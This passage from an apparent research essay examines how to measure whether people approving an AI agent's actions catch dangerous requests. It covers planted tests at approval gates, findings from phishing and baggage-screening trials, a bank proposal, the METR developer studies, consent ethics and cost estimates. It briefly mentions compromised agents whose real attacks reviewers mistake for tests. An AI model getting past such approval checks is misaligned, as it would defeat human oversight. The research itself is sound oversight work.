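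The 12.7% follows from the published rates for each email, which ranged from 1.8% for a notice about an Outlook password to 30.8% for a change in holiday policy. Even the rates for two emails about staff benefits differed fourfold. Likewise, a company that planted only one kind of dangerous command would mainly learn how convincing that command was, so it needs to plant several kinds and assign them randomly.

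Clicking a link in a fake phishing email is comparable to approving a dangerous request, but an employee who doesn't click hasn't necessarily refused anything, because they may never have opened the email. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, staff reported about 9% of the fake emails as suspicious and clicked on 6%. For most of the rest, nobody knows whether the person recognized the trick or ignored the message. Planted tests work better at an approval gate because the agent waits for an answer.

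Both trials also suggest that a company may not be able to solve the problem by finding its careless reviewers. Some employees in Lain's trial saw warnings on the fake emails, which reduced clicks considerably. If everyone with the same type of warning had been equally likely to click on any email, about 35% of employees would have clicked at least once, compared with the actual 32%. Some people were more prone to click than others, but mistakes were far from confined to a careless few. Ho and colleagues likewise found that avoiding one email did not strongly predict avoiding the next. If approvals work the same way, routing risky requests to people who passed a test would help less than one might expect.

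### A proposal for banks

Nobody seems to have published a planted test of people who approve an AI agent's actions at work, but Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues propose one in detail in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026). They suggest that financial institutions document what each of their agents may do, how much it does alone and how it is contained. At one of their levels of autonomy, a person approves every material action. For example, an agent might collect a loan applicant's details and pause for approval before each entry into the bank's system.

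Under the proposal, a bank can't claim this level just because its software asks for approval. The approval logs have to show that people take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If staff approve by reflex, the bank has to classify the agent as more autonomous. Hsu and colleagues suggest supplementing the logs with planted tests. Reviewers would periodically see a proposal that is materially incorrect but harmless, and the system would intercept it before it took effect.

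Incorrect proposals make good tests because many of them look fine to an outsider. For example, a planted loan entry might give an income that doesn't match the applicant's payslips. A reviewer can catch the mismatch only by checking the documents, so the test measures whether she did her job, whereas a plainly destructive command would measure only whether she read the prompt.

However, a bank would be assessing itself, at least at the lower levels of assurance that Hsu and colleagues describe. It could plant obvious errors to get a good result. Failure rates in the phishing trial differed 17-fold between emails, so the choice of errors could matter a lot. Having an independent assessor choose them would remove most of this temptation. Hsu and colleagues also leave open whether tests of complacency predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations. Answering that would require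 comparing reviewers' test results with the real errors they later let through.

### When people expect a test

Staff can learn to recognise tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, note that some of the fictional threats projected onto X-ray images look artificial, which may undermine the method. An early plan for testing the system, Monichetti and Snyder's *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image* (2000), already included a comparison of screeners' hits, misses and false alarms on fictional and real threats. Researchers could run a similar check for agents by mixing planted requests with dangerous ones that agents really made, and asking people who won't take part in the test to pick out the planted ones.

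People can also recognize a test by clues outside the request. Lain's partner company put warnings on the fake emails but not on real ones that its filter flagged as suspicious. Employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for those who saw a short warning and 1,289 for those who saw a detailed one. The warnings probably helped, but Lain and colleagues acknowledge that some employees may have learned to associate a warning with an exercise. A company that shows its new approval screen only during tests will have the same problem.

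Tests also make dangerous requests more common. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a developer who sees 100 requests a day meets about two dangerous ones a year. Ten tests a year would raise that to 12. Suppose she has a d′ of 2, sets the best threshold for the prevalence she sees, and catches 20% of dangerous requests without tests. If she believed all 12 were real, the sixfold rise in prevalence would increase her catch rate to about 52%.

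But she knows about the tests. If she doesn't care whether she catches them, the average loss from a miss falls to a sixth of what it was, because ten of the 12 requests are harmless. In the threshold formula this cancels the rise in prevalence, and she still catches 20%. If a missed test embarrasses her or reaches her manager, she has a new reason to be careful and her catch rate rises again. So punishing people for failing tests is unfair and also makes the results less accurate. Real people won't calculate any of this, but a company can check for the effect by giving some staff one test a year and others ten, and comparing the groups.

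A more serious danger is that someone mistakes a real attack for a test. She may refuse the request but not report it, so the compromised agent keeps running. Or she may stop worrying about mistakes because she assumes the company is blocking anything harmful. The phishing trial found possible signs of this second reaction. Among employees who remembered the training page, 43% said seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Lain and colleagues suggest that this false sense of security could explain why employees who saw the page clicked more. The evidence is thin, since only 151 of the 1,000 employees they contacted completed the questionnaire. In the healthcare trial, by contrast, training slightly reduced failures.

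Interception and delivery can fail in less obvious ways than by letting a command run by accident. In the healthcare trial, a wrongly configured mail filter quarantined nearly all the fake emails for one group in each of two months, and in other months Microsoft's software opened links that only employees should have opened. Ho and colleagues had to remove the affected data. At an approval gate, a standing rule or a classifier could similarly answer the planted request before anyone sees it. A test can also disrupt the workplace, as when Lain's partner company cancelled a fake email from its chief executive because it caused internal confusion.

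Finally, a planted test at the approval step misses checking that happens at other points. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that, besides approving actions, they set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result. A developer who approves everything and then reads every changed line will fail the test. Counting this as a failure of oversight is right if the planted action was irreversible, but too harsh if it was a bad edit that she would have found an hour later.

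### Deceiving people at work

Employees can't easily avoid a test that arrives through the tools they need for their job, whereas people in a laboratory can leave. Their employer also has power over them, so they may not feel free to refuse consent.

Employees in the phishing trials knew that exercises took place, but they were not asked for individual consent. Lain's partner company did not ask for consent to the study or debrief people afterwards. The research team did not apply to a review board because their university doesn't require review for anonymised data. At the healthcare organisation, a review board ruled that the work was not human-subjects research, since the data already existed and were anonymous. The organisation had assured staff that their results would not affect their employment.

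Researchers who design their own dangerous requests and insert them into people's work shouldn't count on the same ruling. In the United States, the federal rules on research with people let a review board waive or alter informed consent if:

- the study poses no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of everyday life;
- researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
- the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare;
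- participants receive the relevant information afterwards, where appropriate;
- any use of identifiable data is necessary.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code also requires psychologists to explain any deception by the end of data collection and to let participants withdraw their data.

A well-designed planted test could plausibly meet these conditions. A request that can't run adds little to the risks of working with an agent that sometimes makes dangerous requests anyway, and announcing the time of each test would defeat its purpose. Asking for general consent first makes the case stronger, because people then agree to some deception and the details are all they don't know. However, people who opt out may differ from those who stay, and the announcement may put staff on guard, though waiting several weeks before the first test should reduce that effect.

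The hardest condition to meet is probably the one about rights and welfare. A developer who approves a fake request to delete a customer database may be badly shaken, and a record of it could damage her career. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish people. In practice, managers should see only group results, and the company should delete the link between names and decisions after the debriefing. A convincing test message about a leaked password could also send a whole team rushing to change its credentials, so someone outside the team who knows about the test has to be on call to stop that.

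### Bringing one's own project

Researchers can also raise the stakes in a study that people knowingly join. A participant might let an agent work on her own code repository, or let it shop with her money and keep what it buys. The researchers make a backup first and allow only actions they can undo. The customers who used their own bank accounts in the study by Schechter and colleagues did this kind of task.

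Backing up the project protects the participant but also reduces what she can lose. If she knows about the backup, she loses perhaps an hour after a wrong approval while someone restores the files. If the researchers hide it, they are deceiving her about the risk. No backup can undo a leak, so a study that allows only reversible actions can't put real secrets at stake. Researchers can still plant requests that would leak secrets, because those requests are never carried out, and the participant still has a reason to care about her own project.

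In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants supervise agents in a live web environment, using four strategies that differed in how much people delegated and how closely they were involved. The websites and the agents' mistakes were real, not scripted. But working on live websites doesn't in itself put a participant's own money or accounts at risk, so the study is better evidence about realistic mistakes than about real losses.

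Chen and colleagues found that the strategy affected how often problematic actions occurred more reliably than it affected whether people corrected them. Strategies based on a plan went with fewer such actions, but did not improve people's interventions as much once something went wrong. A live study like this has a complication that scripted studies avoid, because each group of participants faces a different set of dangerous actions. Here is an invented example with 100 tasks per strategy, in which people catch 80% of obvious problems and 20% of subtle ones:

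| | Without a plan | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious problems | 30 | 5 |
| Subtle problems | 10 | 10 |
| Caught | 26 of 40 (65%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Got through | 14 | 9 |

The plan prevents most of the obvious problems. The remaining ones are harder to catch, so the catch rate falls by 25 points even though fewer problems get through. Live studies should therefore report how many dangerous actions get through per task as well as the catch rate.

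### Developers who won't work the old way

The best evidence on what it takes to study people on their own projects comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues had 16 developers complete 246 real tasks in repositories they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Their mistaken estimate is a good reason not to rely on approvers' own estimates of how carefully they check.

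The 16 developers earned $150 an hour, and their 246 tasks took two hours on average, so their pay came to about $74,000, or roughly $4,600 each. If researchers had planted one dangerous request in every task, they would have paid $300 for each decision, before other costs. Because the 246 decisions would have come from only 16 people, they would be worth about 64 independent ones, assuming the same correlation of 0.2 between one person's decisions as the earlier sample sizes.

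METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both intervals included zero. METR considers the data only very weak evidence about the size of any change, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were probably missing. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably made this worse.

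An approval study can allow AI use, but it may have to ask developers to approve actions by hand, which many have stopped doing. Suppose that a quarter of developers would decline such a study and would catch 10% of dangerous requests if they took part, while the others catch 40%. The study would report a catch rate of 40%, although the rate across all developers would be 32.5%. Developers may also keep their most valuable repositories out of the study, which removes the stakes that the design is meant to include.

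METR is considering several changes, some of which suit approval studies better than others. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay should persuade more people to take part, though a few days is too short for learned trust to develop. Giving everyone the same fixed task would stop people from holding tasks back, but they would no longer be working on their own projects. Assigning each developer to one condition for the whole study would also stop them from choosing tasks to suit the condition, but METR expects more developers to drop out and statistical power to fall.

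Studying people at their real work can also limit a study's size, whatever the budget. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) followed tutors for three months as they did their everyday oversight work on a lecture course. The course had few tutors, so the study had eight participants. They used the modified interface for only about three weeks.

### What a dangerous decision costs

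The budget below compares the cost of one usable dangerous decision, which is a case where a suitable person saw a planted request and answered it. The laboratory's rate of $100 an hour is halfway between METR's two rates, and the other prices are assumptions.

- **Online study:** 300 people each spend half an hour on 60 requests, six of them planted, for $10 including the platform's fee. Fifteen per cent of the sessions are unusable. Writing the script and building the screen costs $20,000.
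- **Laboratory study:** 60 professional developers each spend two hours on a set of tasks for $200, and recruiting and supervising each of them costs another $200. Each sees four planted requests, as many as the seeded defects per person in *Looks Fine to Me*. Ten per cent of the sessions are unusable. Set-up costs $30,000.
- **Planted test:** 400 employees get one test each. Briefing and debriefing take half an hour of paid time, worth $50. A quarter of the tests never reach anyone, because people are on leave or have switched off their prompts. Building and checking the interception, ethical and legal review, and keeping someone on call cost $100,000.

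| | Online study | Laboratory study | Planted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $23,000 | $54,000 | $120,000 |
| Usable dangerous decisions | 1,530 | 216 | 300 |
| Cost of each | $15 | $250 | $400 |
| Equivalent independent decisions | 765 | 135 | 300 |
| Cost of each | $30 | $400 | $400 |
| Cost of one more usable decision | $2 | $111 | $67 |

The online study is by far the cheapest, and the laboratory study loses its advantage over the planted test once the calculation accounts for several decisions by the same person. Most of the planted test's cost is set-up. If the maker of the agent built the feature once for all its customers, each company might pay little more than the $67. Even at $400, a planted test costs far less than searching nearly four million real prompts for 384 dangerous ones, which, with labelling at $50 an hour, would cost more than $4,000 for each dangerous prompt.

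Another $10,000 spent on the online study would buy about 5,000 more decisions, but none by people with something to lose.

### A large experiment and a small check

Planted tests give more credible estimates of catch rates, but comparing designs with them takes many participants. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed about 2,700 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a five-point difference between types of training, and few companies have that many approvers. It therefore makes sense to compare designs in a large laboratory experiment and use a small planted test to measure how far the laboratory catch rates are from those at work. Evans and colleagues' mammography study similarly put the same cases in a clinic and a laboratory.

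Suppose a laboratory experiment finds catch rates of 48% with a company's current approval screen and 66% with a new one. The company then plants the same kinds of request in its developers' work, using only the current screen, and they catch 25%. If moving from the laboratory to work lowers both screens equally on the d′ − t scale, the prediction for the new screen at work is

Φ[Φ⁻¹(0.66) + Φ⁻¹(0.25) − Φ⁻¹(0.48)] ≈ 42%.

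With 1,000 independent decisions per screen in the laboratory and 300 at work, the 95% interval runs from 34% to 49%. With only 100 at work, it runs from 31% to 53%. With 300 at work, even an infinitely large laboratory experiment would narrow the interval only to between 36% and 48%, so once the laboratory part has 1,000 decisions per screen, any spare money should go to the planted test.

The interval does not cover the risk that the move affects the two screens differently, for instance because hurried developers skim the new one. To check this, the company could show the new screen to half of its developers and plant requests on both screens. With 150 decisions on each screen, it would have about an 80% chance of noticing if the new screen's lead had disappeared, but would probably not notice if the lead had only halved. A company that can run only one such check should test the screen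 whose advantage depends most on developers' patience.
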